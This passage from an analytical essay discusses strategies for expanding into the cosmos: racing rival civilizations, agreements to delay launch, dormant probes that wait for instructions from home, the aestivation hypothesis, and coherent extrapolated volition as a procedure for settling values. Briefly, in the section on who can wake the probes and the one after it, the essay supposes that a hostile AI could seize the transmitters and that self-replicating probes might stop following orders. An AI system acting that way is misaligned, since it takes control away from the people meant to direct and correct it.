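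These estimates assume that humanity's date is typical of when grabby civilizations begin, which may be wrong. The model also doesn't specify whether civilizations fight when they meet or keep peaceful borders. But the model's starting dates are so far apart that a delay of ten thousand years hardly matters. In one scenario, the middle half of those dates spans about 6 billion years.

### A rival that is already visible

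Seeing an alien civilization would be much worse news than suspecting one. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) works out what happens if a young civilization sees another at the very start of its expansion and launches at once, assuming that both travel at the same speed and neither shares territory nor fights. The rival keeps expanding while its light travels to the observer. If it is 3 billion light-years away and expands at 99% of light speed, its frontier is only about 30 million light-years away by the time anyone here sees it start.

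Olson's formulas give the share of its otherwise reachable volume that the younger civilization would still get:

| Speed of both civilizations | Share left to the younger one |
|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 55% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

Above about 75% of light speed, faster ships reduce the amount of territory the younger civilization gets, not just its share, because they help the rival more. Distance gives surprisingly little protection, since a rival 8 billion light-years away would leave only about twice as much territory as one just outside our supercluster. With two visible rivals 90 degrees apart in the sky, a civilization expanding at more than about 76% of light speed would run into one of them in every direction.

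Nearly all of this loss comes from the rival's head start, which nobody here could undo. Waiting longer would still add only modestly to it. At 99% of light speed, waiting another ten thousand years would lose about 0.03% of what was left, and waiting a million years would lose about 3%. After 30 million years, the rival would be here and nothing would be left.

An empty sky is weak evidence that there is no such rival, because a civilization expanding at close to light speed arrives soon after its own light, which leaves little time to see it coming. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, estimates the chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible as $1-v^3$, where $v$ is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. That is 27% at 90% of light speed and 3% at 99%. The estimate depends on a disputed rule of reasoning, which favours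 theories on which observers like us are more likely to exist, but fast expansion would be hard to see even if that rule is wrong.

### A rival in the same solar system

The same geometry covers rivals much closer to home. Suppose there are only two civilizations, and each can reach far beyond the other's home. The one that starts $T$ years late eventually gets a share of the distant galaxies equal to

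$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{vT}{D}\right)$$

as long as $vT$ is less than $D$. Otherwise the rival reaches its home before it launches, and it gets nothing. For a ten-thousand-year delay at close to light speed, the shares are:

| Distance between the two homes | Share left to the late starter |
|---|---|
| 10,000 light-years or less | none |
| 20,000 light-years | 25% |
| 100,000 light-years | 45% |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 49.8% |

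Two groups in the same solar system live only light-hours apart. If one launches a week before the other at the same speed, it reaches every shared target a week earlier. There is no halfway point where the later group can stop it. A group that delays even briefly could lose every target its rival claims, unless its own ships are faster.

However, the rival may not be able to claim everything at once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating a one-kilogram probe for each of 10 billion galaxies to 99% of light speed would take, at minimum, less than a minute of the Sun's total output. A group that controlled only a millionth of that output would need more than five months. To launch Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter fleet, which takes 2.3 hours of the Sun's total output, the same group would need about 260 years. A second group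 that started a few years later could still reach most of the galaxies first, unless the first group's early settlements were already launching their own probes.

One group might also win the race before anyone leaves the solar system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country or company that grabs resources in space first could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting dominance, without attacking anyone or even making others poorer. A group that dominated the solar system could prevent other launches and, with no rivals nearby, take as long as it liked to reflect. It is doubtful that it would. In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill expects a dictator to reflect less, since a dictator need never hear an opposing argument.

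### Whether the first to arrive can stay

Arriving first matters only if the first arrival can keep what it takes. It can under defence-dominance, and MacAskill concludes that the first allocation of star systems might then last indefinitely. On Earth, conquest has kept moving borders. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage for a while, but attackers eventually found ways round them. If defenders still have the advantage once there are no new weapons left to invent, conquest will stop moving borders.

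A mistake in the rule for the first allocation would then be permanent. Finders-keepers would entrench whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would entrench the richest. If a body assigned star systems according to a principle, any flaw in that principle could become permanent. Forethought accepts that owners might later trade systems or give them away, but expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one.

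Defenders' advantages between stars, such as shorter supply lines and targets that can keep moving, are even greater between galaxies. By the time a laser beam from Andromeda arrived, the information used to aim it would be 5 million years old. A missile can correct its aim on the way, but it travels more slowly than light. A defender who saw one launched at 90% of light speed would have almost 280,000 years' warning and would only have to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet has to brake, which makes it conspicuous.

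But these advantages depend on having a galaxy's worth of industry, and a probe that has just landed has no industry yet. It needs time to build before a rival arrives. If its industry doubles every month, a year's lead gives it 4,096 times as much as the rival, while a week's lead gives it only about 17% more. If doubling takes a thousand years, as in Freitas's early design, even a year's lead gives it less than 0.1% more.

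Galaxies are also so large that a short lead may decide who gets a particular star without deciding who gets the galaxy around it. Olson assumes that probes fill a galaxy much faster than they cross between galaxies, which is reasonable for distant civilizations that arrive millions of years apart but not for neighbours whose probes arrive a year apart. Armstrong and Sandberg cite at least 50 million years for settling a galactic disk. At that rate, a probe that landed on the far side of a galaxy ten thousand years after its rival would still find nearly all of it empty. The first group could respond by sending hundreds of probes to each galaxy, and it would probably have enough energy to do so if it had most of the Sun's output.

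### Racing before values are settled

In an online exchange about how the future might become locked in, one commenter argued that a race into space would damage values in two ways. The commenter's best guess is that building near-light-speed probes will take less time than working out what to do with the cosmos. In a race, each side would have to launch as soon as its probes were ready, so the probes would carry aims that their makers would have rejected after more thought. Each side would also put most of its computing power into winning, leaving little for moral inquiry.

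The guess about timing seems right, because the speed of light limits how good a probe can get, while moral inquiry has no known end. The worry about effort is also more serious than it looks, because small sacrifices compound. Suppose a group's industry doubles every month when all its effort goes into growth, and the rate of doubling falls in proportion to the share of effort it spends on other things. If it spends 1% of its effort on reflection, after a year it will have 8% less industry than a rival that spends none. If it spends 10%, it will have 56% less.

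The commenter concedes that one side may have a lead and could use some of it to reflect before launching. How much that helps depends on how fast people, or their AI systems, can think. On the learning curve used earlier, a year's lead adds about a thousandth of a point to a launch worth 64. If AI could do ten thousand years' reflection in a year, the same lead would add 9 points. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is, and its rivals have strong reasons to hide their progress. If it has a five-year lead but thinks the lead is only five months, it will launch too early.

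The commenter also points out that the cosmos can be divided, so a group that launches late may still get part of it. If only a narrow range of outcomes has much value, a small part could be enough to justify waiting. Suppose a group would achieve 10% of each galaxy's potential by acting on its hurried aims and all of it by acting on its considered aims. If the rival's galaxies are worth nothing, the group does better to wait as long as it can still get more than a tenth of the galaxies. This argument doesn't apply if a group that launches second gets no galaxies.

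### How decisive being first would have to be

The launch model can show how much depends on this. In it, launching now is worth 64 and waiting is worth 73 before any risk. Let $p$ be the chance that a local rival launches during the wait, $\delta$ the share of the galaxies the waiting group then loses, and $u$ the worth of a galaxy in the rival's hands. Waiting is better as long as

$$p\,\delta<\frac{9}{73-u}$$

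The table gives the highest chance of a rival launch at which waiting still wins.

| Share of galaxies lost to a rival that launches first | Rival's galaxies worth 0 | Worth 10 | Worth 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 14% | 33% |
| Half | 25% | 29% | 67% |
| A tenth | any | any | any |

A fairly small chance of a rival launch is enough to justify going now if coming second means losing everything, but even a certain rival launch is not enough if it means losing only a tenth. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because the loss depends on how fast probes multiply after landing, how quickly they spread through a galaxy and whether defenders can hold small footholds, and nobody has tested any of these.

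The last column comes from the earlier example of two plans. A group that gives its own plan a 60% chance of being right and its rival's plan 40% should value the rival's galaxies at 46, which is not so far below the 64 it expects from its own hurried launch. If it thought the two plans equally likely to be right, it would have no moral reason to race. To justify a race, a group has to be confident that its own unexamined values are better than its rival's. Groups may still race because they want the galaxies for themselves.

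The model's assumption that a group that launches now gets everything overstates the benefit of launching now. Rivals might launch the same week, perhaps because they saw the group preparing.

### What an agreement to wait would need

Negotiation is possible with any rival close enough to take everything. A deal with aliens hundreds of millions of light-years away would come too late to matter, but waiting would lose little to them. Within the solar system, a single launch can break a deal, as Olson also notes, so an agreement has to make launching unattractive to everyone capable of it.

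An agreement to wait would have to divide the galaxies in advance, to avoid a race when the wait ended. The parties could draw lots and exchange galaxies later, once they knew better what they wanted. They should do most of their trading before launch, because people at home could never confirm that settlers too far away to reply had handed over a galaxy. Existing space law prohibits national appropriation of outer space and doesn't provide for this kind of division.

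An agreement to divide up space is worth little if a cheat can take other people's galaxies and hold them. Once everyone has settled, defence-dominance protects stolen galaxies as well as agreed shares, so the parties need to detect preparations for a launch before it happens. MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves by building all their military and police AI systems to uphold a treaty, and letting each other verify this. He thinks this is possible in principle, though it would need much better methods of reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings. The treaty wouldn't have to last forever, so it suits a temporary wait better than a permanent world government would.

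A ban also needs a penalty for launching early. In the earlier example, the group valued a completed reflection at 10, launching first at 12 and losing the race at 2, so without a penalty it would always cheat. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone else will cheat, obeying is worth 9.2 to it. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty would deter it only if it lost more than 5.6, almost half the value of launching first.

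A penalty that large is hard to find for a group that cares only about distant galaxies. Such a group might happily lose everything it owned in the solar system once its probes were on their way. The other parties would have to threaten its claim to the galaxies themselves, perhaps by keeping faster probes in reserve. If a cheat's fleet left at 99% of light speed and the reserve followed a year later at 99.9%, the reserve would overtake it after about 110 light-years, long before either reached another galaxy. But a cheat would want to steal the reserve fleet, so the parties would need to control it jointly. Using it would also end the wait for everyone, unless its probes only held the territory until the reflection was finished.

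## Dormant probes that wait for instructions

If probes could hold territory without using it, a civilization could launch them at once and still take its time settling its values. Each dormant probe would secure a foothold at its target and develop nothing until instructions came from home, where people could take ten thousand years to decide how to use the galaxies.

A fleet of dormant probes would avoid the loss from receding galaxies, but that loss is only about two parts in a million over a wait of ten thousand years. The plan is therefore worthwhile only if it also protects against rivals who launch first or against a catastrophe at home. That depends on details most descriptions leave out, such as what a probe does if it never receives instructions.

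### From new equipment to new aims

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces informal speculation about self-replicating probes to Calder in 1978 and to Boyce and Davies in 1979, before Freitas analysed one in detail and Tipler made the idea famous. Tipler's 1980 remark that radio instructions would keep a probe from becoming obsolete was about its equipment. In the passage that *More Recent Developments* quotes, the probe's makers tell it to build "the latest devices" after it arrives. Tipler adds that whoever controls the machine can use all the resources of its new solar system. The passage doesn't address what should happen if the controllers change their minds about how to use those resources.

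Dormant probes first appeared in plans for observation. *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, outlines a mission in which a probe that finds no intelligent life goes dormant and wakes on a schedule to look again. In the mailing-list message *von neumann probes*, Sujdak (2000) suggested sending several simple probes to each star. The first would look for advanced civilizations, and its radio signal would determine whether a contact probe or a colonization probe switched on.

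*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) is closer to this idea. Its probes survey the galaxy at 1% of light speed, in hops of up to 100 light-years, and finish in about 10 million years. Each colony of machines reports to the colony that launched it and receives new instructions through the same chain, which starts on Earth. If a probe finds complex life, it reports this and does nothing until Earth replies, or at most builds a factory and explores while it waits.

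In MacAskill's Forethought essay, the craft with radio telescopes would also carry an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots to build up industry. He mentions these craft only in passing, while arguing that widespread settlement could come surprisingly soon. Neither he nor Barlow presents remote instruction as a way to put off moral decisions.

### Building and listening

After landing, a dormant probe would build until it had power, spare parts, a receiver and some means of defence, and then stop. This needn't take much material. Barlow's starting equipment weighs about 10 billion kilograms with its fuel, yet he estimates that a factory and 10,000 further probes would use at most a handful of asteroids and comets.

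Sending the instructions would take little energy. People at home wouldn't know exactly where a probe had landed, so their laser beam would have to cover the whole target galaxy, perhaps 100,000 light-years across. Delivering one photon a second to a receiver 1,000 kilometres wide would then take about 180 gigawatts, roughly 1% of the power humanity uses today. Doing the same for all 4.1 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probes could reach would take two-millionths of the Sun's output. (This ignores background light and the stretching of the signal by cosmic expansion.)

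Long instructions are harder to send. At one bit per photon, ten gigabytes would take about 2,500 years to receive, so the senders would need a stronger beam or a bigger receiver. Barlow worries that radio might not carry enough data to update his machines, and suggests sending the updates on small craft that travel ten times as fast as the probes.

### How much thinking fits into the flight

A probe that travels at a fraction $v$ of light speed takes $d/v$ years to reach a target $d$ light-years away. A message that leaves home $T$ years after the probe arrives $T+d$ years after launch. It gets there first if

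$$T < d\left(\frac{1}{v}-1\right)$$

The table gives the longest delay that still allows the message to arrive first.

| Speed of probe | Star 10,000 light-years away | Andromeda | Galaxy a billion light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 10,000 years | 2.5 million years | 1 billion years |
| 80% | 2,500 years | 625,000 years | 250 million years |
| 99% | 100 years | 25,000 years | 10 million years |
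| 99.9% | 10 years | 2,500 years | 1 million years |

If probes travel at 99% of light speed, people could think for ten thousand years after launch, and their message would still reach any target more than about 990,000 light-years away before the probe did. Probes would have to wait for instructions only in the Milky Way and its closest companion galaxies. Slower probes would allow more time to think during the flight but would reach far fewer galaxies, so a civilization that wants more time does better to send fast probes and have them wait on arrival.

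These figures leave out cosmic expansion, which Kipping describes as a drag on anything expanding at less than light speed. The drag doesn't affect light, so the true allowances are longer, especially for the farthest targets. Expansion also sets a deadline for sending instructions, but the edge of the affectable universe moves closer by at most about a light-year per year. People at home would therefore have over 3 billion years to contact even a probe 13.3 billion light-years away, the limit for Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest design.

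A more awkward problem is that a probe unable to listen in flight will miss every message that passes its target before the probe has landed and built a receiver. The formula therefore also gives the earliest useful date for sending a message. Somebody at home would still have to be transmitting 25,000 years after launch to instruct a probe in Andromeda, and 10 million years after launch to instruct one a billion light-years away. If a civilization has a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 10 million years is about one in 22,000.

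There are ways around this. Probes could listen in flight, though a receiver would add to the weight the brakes have to stop. Automatic transmitters could repeat the final instructions for millions of years after their authors had died out. Fast couriers like Barlow's could also carry the instructions to the target and stay there until the probe arrived.

### If no instructions come

Barlow proposes a rule in case humanity dies out or loses interest. Every hundred years, the colonies nearest Earth would send the question "Shall we continue?" If a thousand years went by without a yes, they would signal the rest of the network to stop building probes.

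This works for colonies within 20 light-years, which can get an answer within 40 years. A probe in Andromeda would wait 5 million years for its answer, and probes in most of the affectable universe would never get one. Home would have to send a regular signal that meant "keep waiting", and a probe would follow its default plan once it had missed enough of these signals in a row. If each signal had an independent 10% chance of going astray, a probe would miss ten in a row only once in ten billion times. But a broken receiver would miss all ten, so each galaxy would need several receivers far apart.

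In the launch model, launching now is worth 64 and acting on the results of reflection is worth 73. The model shows how much the default matters when there are no rivals, the probes work, and a catastrophe at home would end the messages without reaching the probes.

| Chance of catastrophe at home | Develop the galaxies now | Dormant probes that never act without orders | Dormant probes that fall back on the launch plan |
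|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| 12% | 64 | 64.2 | 71.9 |
| 50% | 64 | 36.5 | 68.5 |

Probes that never act without orders do no better than staying at home, because the galaxies remain empty if the people who should have sent the orders are dead. Probes that eventually carry out the plan they left with if no orders arrive do better than either expanding immediately or waiting at home. But that default makes sense only for people who expect their present plan to be better than leaving the galaxies empty. Anyone who fears that the plan would fill galaxies with suffering should prefer that the probes stay dormant.

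Once people know what the probes will do by default if no instructions arrive, some will have a reason to stop the instructions. If the probes will eventually carry out the launch plan, its supporters can get what they want by wrecking the transmitters. People who want the galaxies left alone have the same motive if the probes will stay dormant forever. A default that divided the galaxies among several plans might tempt fewer people, since no group would get everything it wanted.

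### Who can wake the probes

A catastrophe at home might not silence the transmitters. A dictator or a hostile AI could capture them and send instructions that every probe would accept as genuine and that nothing sent later could overtake. The captor would only have to transmit, whereas a group that seized power during a wait without probes would still have to build and launch a fleet.

The civilization could make this harder by giving secret keys to ten separate institutions and building probes that obey only messages signed with enough of the keys. Requiring more keys makes theft harder, but it also makes it likelier that nobody can send a valid message. Suppose each key independently has a 10% chance of theft and a 20% chance of loss over the whole wait:

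| Keys required | Chance that thieves get enough | Chance that too few survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.16% | 0.6% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.001% | 12% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 89% |

Real thefts wouldn't be independent, because a revolution or a hostile AI might capture most of the institutions at once. The probes could also hold every instruction for a thousand years before acting, so that people at home had time to cancel a fraudulent one. Waiting another thousand years would sacrifice very little. But if a few keyholders could cancel an instruction, they could also keep the galaxies idle indefinitely, much as a minority could under Ord's supermajority rule.

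Outsiders might try to forge messages. With ordinary digital signatures, the sender keeps a secret key and each probe carries only a public one, so capturing a probe doesn't help a forger. But these signatures rely on math problems that nobody can solve quickly today, and a forger might have millions of years to find a shortcut. Some authentication codes are secure against any amount of computing, but the probe has to carry the same secret as the sender. Anyone who captured a probe could read the secret, so each probe would need a different one.

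Barlow warns that a system able to accept updates is more exposed to computer viruses and to harmful changes in its own software. Passing messages from colony to colony adds to the danger. His survey involves about 1,000 generations of probes, and if each relay had a 0.1% chance of corrupting a message, only 37% of messages would get through 1,000 relays intact. Probes that checked the original signature would ignore the corrupted messages, so they would miss some orders but wouldn't follow false ones.

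Even a small risk of forged instructions matters if waiting at home is safe. With no rivals and a 1% risk of catastrophe at home, a 0.9% chance of a forger waking the probes and wasting the galaxies would cancel the dormant fleet's advantage over waiting. If the risk at home were 12%, the chance of forgery would have to be nearly 11%. Only the risk added by the dormant probes counts, since someone who seized power at home could misuse an ordinary launch too.

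None of these safeguards helps if the probes stop obeying. Barlow suggests limiting their intelligence and building in a maximum number of copies. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that a researcher named Ellery has proposed a similar cap on reproduction. Tipler is less worried. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he calls intelligent probes our "mind children" and says the fear of losing control of them applies equally to our biological descendants. That may be a good reason not to single out machines, but the plan still depends on the probes following orders for ten thousand years or more.

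### Whether a foothold can keep rivals out

A probe that arrives first and then stops building gives up much of the benefit of arriving first. Suppose it builds a thousand times as much industry as a rival probe carries, and then goes dormant. If the rival's industry doubles every month, the rival will catch up in ten months. To keep its lead, the dormant probe has to detect the rival and start building again well before then.

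It could do so within one planetary system. But in a galaxy the size of ours, news of a landing on the far side could take 100,000 years to arrive, so holding the whole galaxy would require a guard at nearly every star. There would be enough material, since 250 billion guards weighing 30 grams each would total 7.5 million tonnes, about the mass of an asteroid 200 metres wide. But each guard would need to be able to build weapons quickly, so the civilization would have a military force spread across the galaxy, which is much more than a passive foothold.

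Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, think a civilization that stored its territory for later would have to leave such guards to keep out invaders, stop young civilizations from damaging the resources, and stop parts of the original civilization from using them early. A newcomer inside the guarded region would have the advantage of fighting at home, but the guards could call for help from a growing area as their signal spread. Defence-dominance would favour the guards at the outer border, provided they had built enough before the attackers arrived.

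A smaller foothold might still be useful against a rival that respected earlier claims, or one that was only slightly ahead. Against a determined rival, a dormant probe would have to start a race as soon as the rival landed, before it could get instructions from home.

### What a claim already assumes

People have to decide before launch whom the guards should keep out and what they should protect. Alien life is the clearest case. Barlow would let Earth decide what to do about each planet with life, and he gives two versions of the rule because even building a factory nearby might go too far. He says that if more than 90% of systems had complex life, a rule of doing nothing would have to change, because otherwise too few colonies would launch further probes.

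Asking Earth for instructions is practical only for nearby probes. A probe in a galaxy a billion light-years away would wait about 2 billion years for advice on what it had found, and by then the living things there might have evolved into something else or died out. It would have to leave home with a rule that defined life and set how much disturbance was acceptable.

Harmless microbes might one day have intelligent descendants who wanted the galaxy for themselves. Barlow points out that a civilization whose probes had explored a whole galaxy could control the growth of any later civilization there, which he calls "galactic hegemony". Sandberg and colleagues note that the simplest way to keep young civilizations from misbehaving is to prevent them from arising. They set this aside for our own surroundings because humanity exists, not because they object to it morally. A civilization unsure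 of its values would presumably want to forbid its guards to prevent new civilizations from arising, but it would have to make a moral decision to do so.

The rule that guards keep rivals out can also do harm. In the example of the two plans, a group should value a galaxy held by its rival at 46 and an empty galaxy at 0. If everyone at home dies and the guards keep all rivals out forever, the result is worse than if the group had sent no fleet. Guards could avoid this by letting others in after a long silence from home, but a patient rival would then have a reason to cause that silence.

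A civilization whose probes gave way to native life, left most material untouched and made no permanent changes would assume less than one whose probes started building at once. It would still assume that it has the right to claim the galaxy, which anyone who wants most of the cosmos left alone would deny.

### Catching the first fleet with a faster one

People could also keep the decision open by launching slightly slower probes first and sending faster ones after them if they change their minds. A probe at 99.9% of light speed could leave up to about 22,700 years after one at 99% and still reach Andromeda first. That is nearly as much time as a radio message allows, and it doesn't require the first probe to follow new instructions. A faster probe that left after 10,000 years would arrive almost 13,000 years before the older one and could use that time to prepare for it.

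Catching the older probe in flight would be much harder. Although the two speeds are close, the faster craft would approach the slower one at about 82% of light speed, as measured from either, so it couldn't gently take control. It could destroy the probe with a speck of dust, but it would first have to find an object at most a few metres across in intergalactic space. Reaching the destination first is more practical, but for destinations closer than about 1.1 million light-years, a recall fleet that left ten thousand years after the probe would arrive too late.

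One participant in an online discussion of intergalactic travel objected that this wastes the first launch. If the civilization can later build probes fast enough to overtake the first ones, it should send them even if nobody has changed their mind, because they would arrive sooner. The first probes would then be useless.

The objection is right if somebody is certain to send the second fleet. But the civilization might die out or split up before it could, and then the first fleet would be the only one. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a whole fleet takes only a few hours of the Sun's output to launch, so sending the first one as insurance would use little energy. The benefit of speed is also smaller than the objection implies. If burning stars waste about one part in 10 billion of a galaxy's value each year, arriving in Andromeda 13,000 years earlier saves about one part in a million.

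But the insurance is only as good as the first fleet's plan. If the second fleet never comes, any wrong civilization the probes have already built will remain, whereas dormant probes can at least follow a default that somebody chose for this case. A civilization could also combine the methods by sending messages to probes that obey them and keeping a fast fleet ready for those that don't.

### Waiting for a colder universe

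Sandberg and colleagues take the idea of securing resources now and using them later to its extreme. They were trying to explain why we see no aliens. Their answer, the aestivation hypothesis, is that advanced civilizations have already claimed large regions and gone dormant until the universe is colder. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.)

Like Ord's estimate of how much a colder universe would help, the hypothesis depends on the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is

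$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The coldest thing available for dumping waste heat will eventually be the radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will stop mattering, because the expansion of space itself produces faint radiation that never gets colder than about $2.7\times10^{-30}$ degrees. A given amount of energy could then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can today. On this reckoning, the Earth's mass alone could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now.

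The full gain is out of reach in practice, because a civilization running that cold would pause for about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure while the heat leaked away. Sandberg and colleagues think it might make sense to begin when the background has cooled to around a hundred-millionth of a degree, in about 270 billion years. The multiplier would then be about 300 million.

Their hypothesis needs six assumptions. Three of them only help to explain why we see no aliens: other civilizations matured long before ours, some of them aestivate, and this is hard to detect. A civilization that wanted to follow the strategy itself would need only the other three assumptions to hold: that it can expand widely, coordinate its members, and keep control of what it has claimed.

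Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the disorder removed by erasing a bit has to go somewhere, but not necessarily into the background radiation. The universe today is full of hot and cold objects that are far from maximum disorder. An engine running between two of them can power the erasures and put the disorder into the colder one. One bit of spare order erases one bit of error whatever the temperature of the background radiation, so waiting for the universe to cool gains nothing.

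Waiting starts to help only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference in temperature within it. Bennett and colleagues model what remains as a store of heat with capacity $C$. If it is $x$ times as hot as the background, the number of bits it can erase is

$$N=\frac{C\,(x-1-\ln x)}{k\ln 2}$$

If the store is ten times as hot as the background, the bracket equals about 6.7. If the civilization waits until the background is a thousand times colder, the bracket is about 9,990, nearly 1,500 times as large. A civilization that used up the temperature difference at once would gain almost nothing from the later cooling. Even then, it could postpone the wait by walling off parts of the background radiation as additional stores, for as long as it could find matter to build the walls.

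Bennett and colleagues admit that their model leaves out features of the universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions. If their conclusion holds, physics gives no reason to leave a claimed galaxy idle today, and it adds a reason to claim as much matter as possible, even matter that seems useless. The case for keeping probes dormant would then have to depend on what people learned about their values while the probes waited.

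Distant probes that wait for the universe to cool would also lose contact with home before they start work. In roughly 150 billion years, no signal from home will be able to reach any galaxy outside the Local Group, and the earliest starting date that Sandberg and colleagues suggest is more than 100 billion years later. The probes would therefore have to receive their final instructions long before using them. Since nobody could renegotiate the plan, Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization unsure of its values should leave room for other theories of value, and perhaps for the aims of aliens it meets.

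Storing a galaxy for that long would also require decisions. Stars turn so little of their mass into light that Sandberg and colleagues see little reason to put them out. However, about 2.5% of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes, where it can still supply energy but can no longer be used as building material. A civilization that needed the material might have its probes stop the heaviest stars from forming, while one that cared only about energy could let them form. A probe without instructions would have no basis for choosing, and heavy stars that formed while it waited would turn some of the building material into black holes.

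## Continuing moral reflection while expanding

A civilization could also let settlers start building as soon as they arrive, while moral reflection continues in every settlement. Unlike dormant probes, the settlements would contain people or AI systems who could notice a mistake and change course without orders from home. But they might be too far apart to take part in a single debate.

### How far a debate can stretch

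| Message from the Sun to | Distance (light-years) | Time for an answer | Exchanges in ten thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest star | 4.2 | 8.5 years | about 1,200 |
| A point one Milky Way's width away | 100,000 | 200,000 years | none |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 5 million years | none |

Settlers around the nearest stars could take part in a ten-thousand-year reflection much as scholars once did by letter. Settlers in Andromeda could not, because getting an answer to a single objection would take about five million years, enough time for people at home to complete 500 such reflections.

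Beyond the Local Group, the expansion of space also limits how many messages can ever arrive. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out the limit by treating the radius of the affectable universe, $R_{max}$, as a budget of distance. A message sent over a distance $R$ uses up $R$ of the budget. A ship travelling at a fraction $v$ of light speed uses up $R/v$, because light could have gone that far during the flight. If a new settlement and its home galaxy are to exchange $n$ messages in turn, starting with one from the settlement, the greatest possible distance between them is

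$$R_n=\frac{v\,R_{max}}{1+vn}$$

and the share of the civilization's final volume within that distance is $1/(1+vn)^3$. When $v$ is about 0.26, half of the final volume is too far away to send even one message home. If expansion is faster than that, most of the volume can never signal home, and close to light speed the silent share reaches seven-eighths. The formula gives these shares:

| Messages possible after founding | Expansion at 26% of light speed | At 50% | At 99% |
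|---|---|---|---|
| At least one, to home | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| At least two, so home can reply | 28% | 13% | 3.8% |
| At least ten | 2% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Slower ships wouldn't keep all settlements in a single debate. They would reduce the share of territory that can't get a reply from home, mainly because they would never reach most of the region where replies are impossible. The region that can get a reply holds about seven times as much territory at 99% of light speed as at 26%.

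Settlers in the nearest galaxies could keep arguing with people in the Milky Way for a very long time. Olson calculates that settlers in NGC 300, about 6 million light-years away, could exchange some 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, and those in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light-years, about 70. Within the Local Group, the number of messages has no such limit.

Settlements out of touch with home could still talk to each other. Suppose ships travelling at 99% of light speed establish a settlement 12 billion light-years away. The trip uses 12.1 billion of Olson's 16.6 billion light-years, and the remaining 4.5 billion are enough for about 450 successive messages between the settlement and a neighbour 10 million light-years away. The civilization would have many overlapping local debates, with arguments travelling outwards more easily than inwards. A moral discovery made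 at home could reach distant settlers, but people at home would never learn of any flaw the settlers found in it.

### Sending values or sending a procedure

The launchers could give every settlement the same fixed values and amend them later by message. As with dormant probes, early amendments would reach most galaxies before the fleet did, so settlers there would have nothing to undo. But to correct a rule that has worked badly in a particular settlement, people at home would have to hear from that settlement and reply. If expansion runs at 99% of light speed, this is possible for less than 4% of the final volume. Everywhere else, a bad rule about digital minds could stay in force even if everyone living under it could see what was wrong.

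The other possibility is to send a procedure for working out values and let each settlement run it alone. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed this idea, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity, for AI systems rather than for probes. Pablo's EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating the values directly. Haggstrom (2014) discusses a version Bostrom calls moral rightness, in which a superintelligent AI works out what is morally right and acts on it. If there is no moral truth, this version gives a settlement nothing to aim at.

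In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a version that doesn't need moral truth. He suggests that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who knows it is in box B wouldn't help Fred by giving him box A. The AI would correct humanity's moral mistakes in the same way, which is much harder because people today might not recognise the corrected wishes.

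The AI would act on these corrected wishes only where they agree strongly enough. Where humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't made yet, it would leave the options open. It would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to cause one. That rule is useful for a settlement about to do something permanent. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building such detailed rules into the starting version, because they might make it too hard to change.

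A procedure is attractive because people may agree on it before they agree on the answers. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares this to the case of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other write his figure into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. Groups that disagree about how galaxies should be used could similarly agree on a procedure and launch much sooner than if they waited to settle that question.

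But a procedure can contain mistakes too. One proposal for settling moral disagreements is to have the parties bargain and, if they can't agree, let a randomly chosen party decide everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. Without a bargain, the other 99% can expect $0.99\times1-0.01\times100=-0.01$, which is worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over every galaxy in return for a promise not to build the hell. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem and concedes that he might not have reliably noticed such a flaw himself. A civilization that had already launched probes with this bargaining rule would have spread the flaw to every galaxy they reached.

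Somebody could check the result before a settlement acts on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He worries that the judge might veto real moral progress, just as many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000. Each distant settlement would need its own judge, since people at home couldn't see the outcome in time, or at all.

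### Whether isolated settlements would agree

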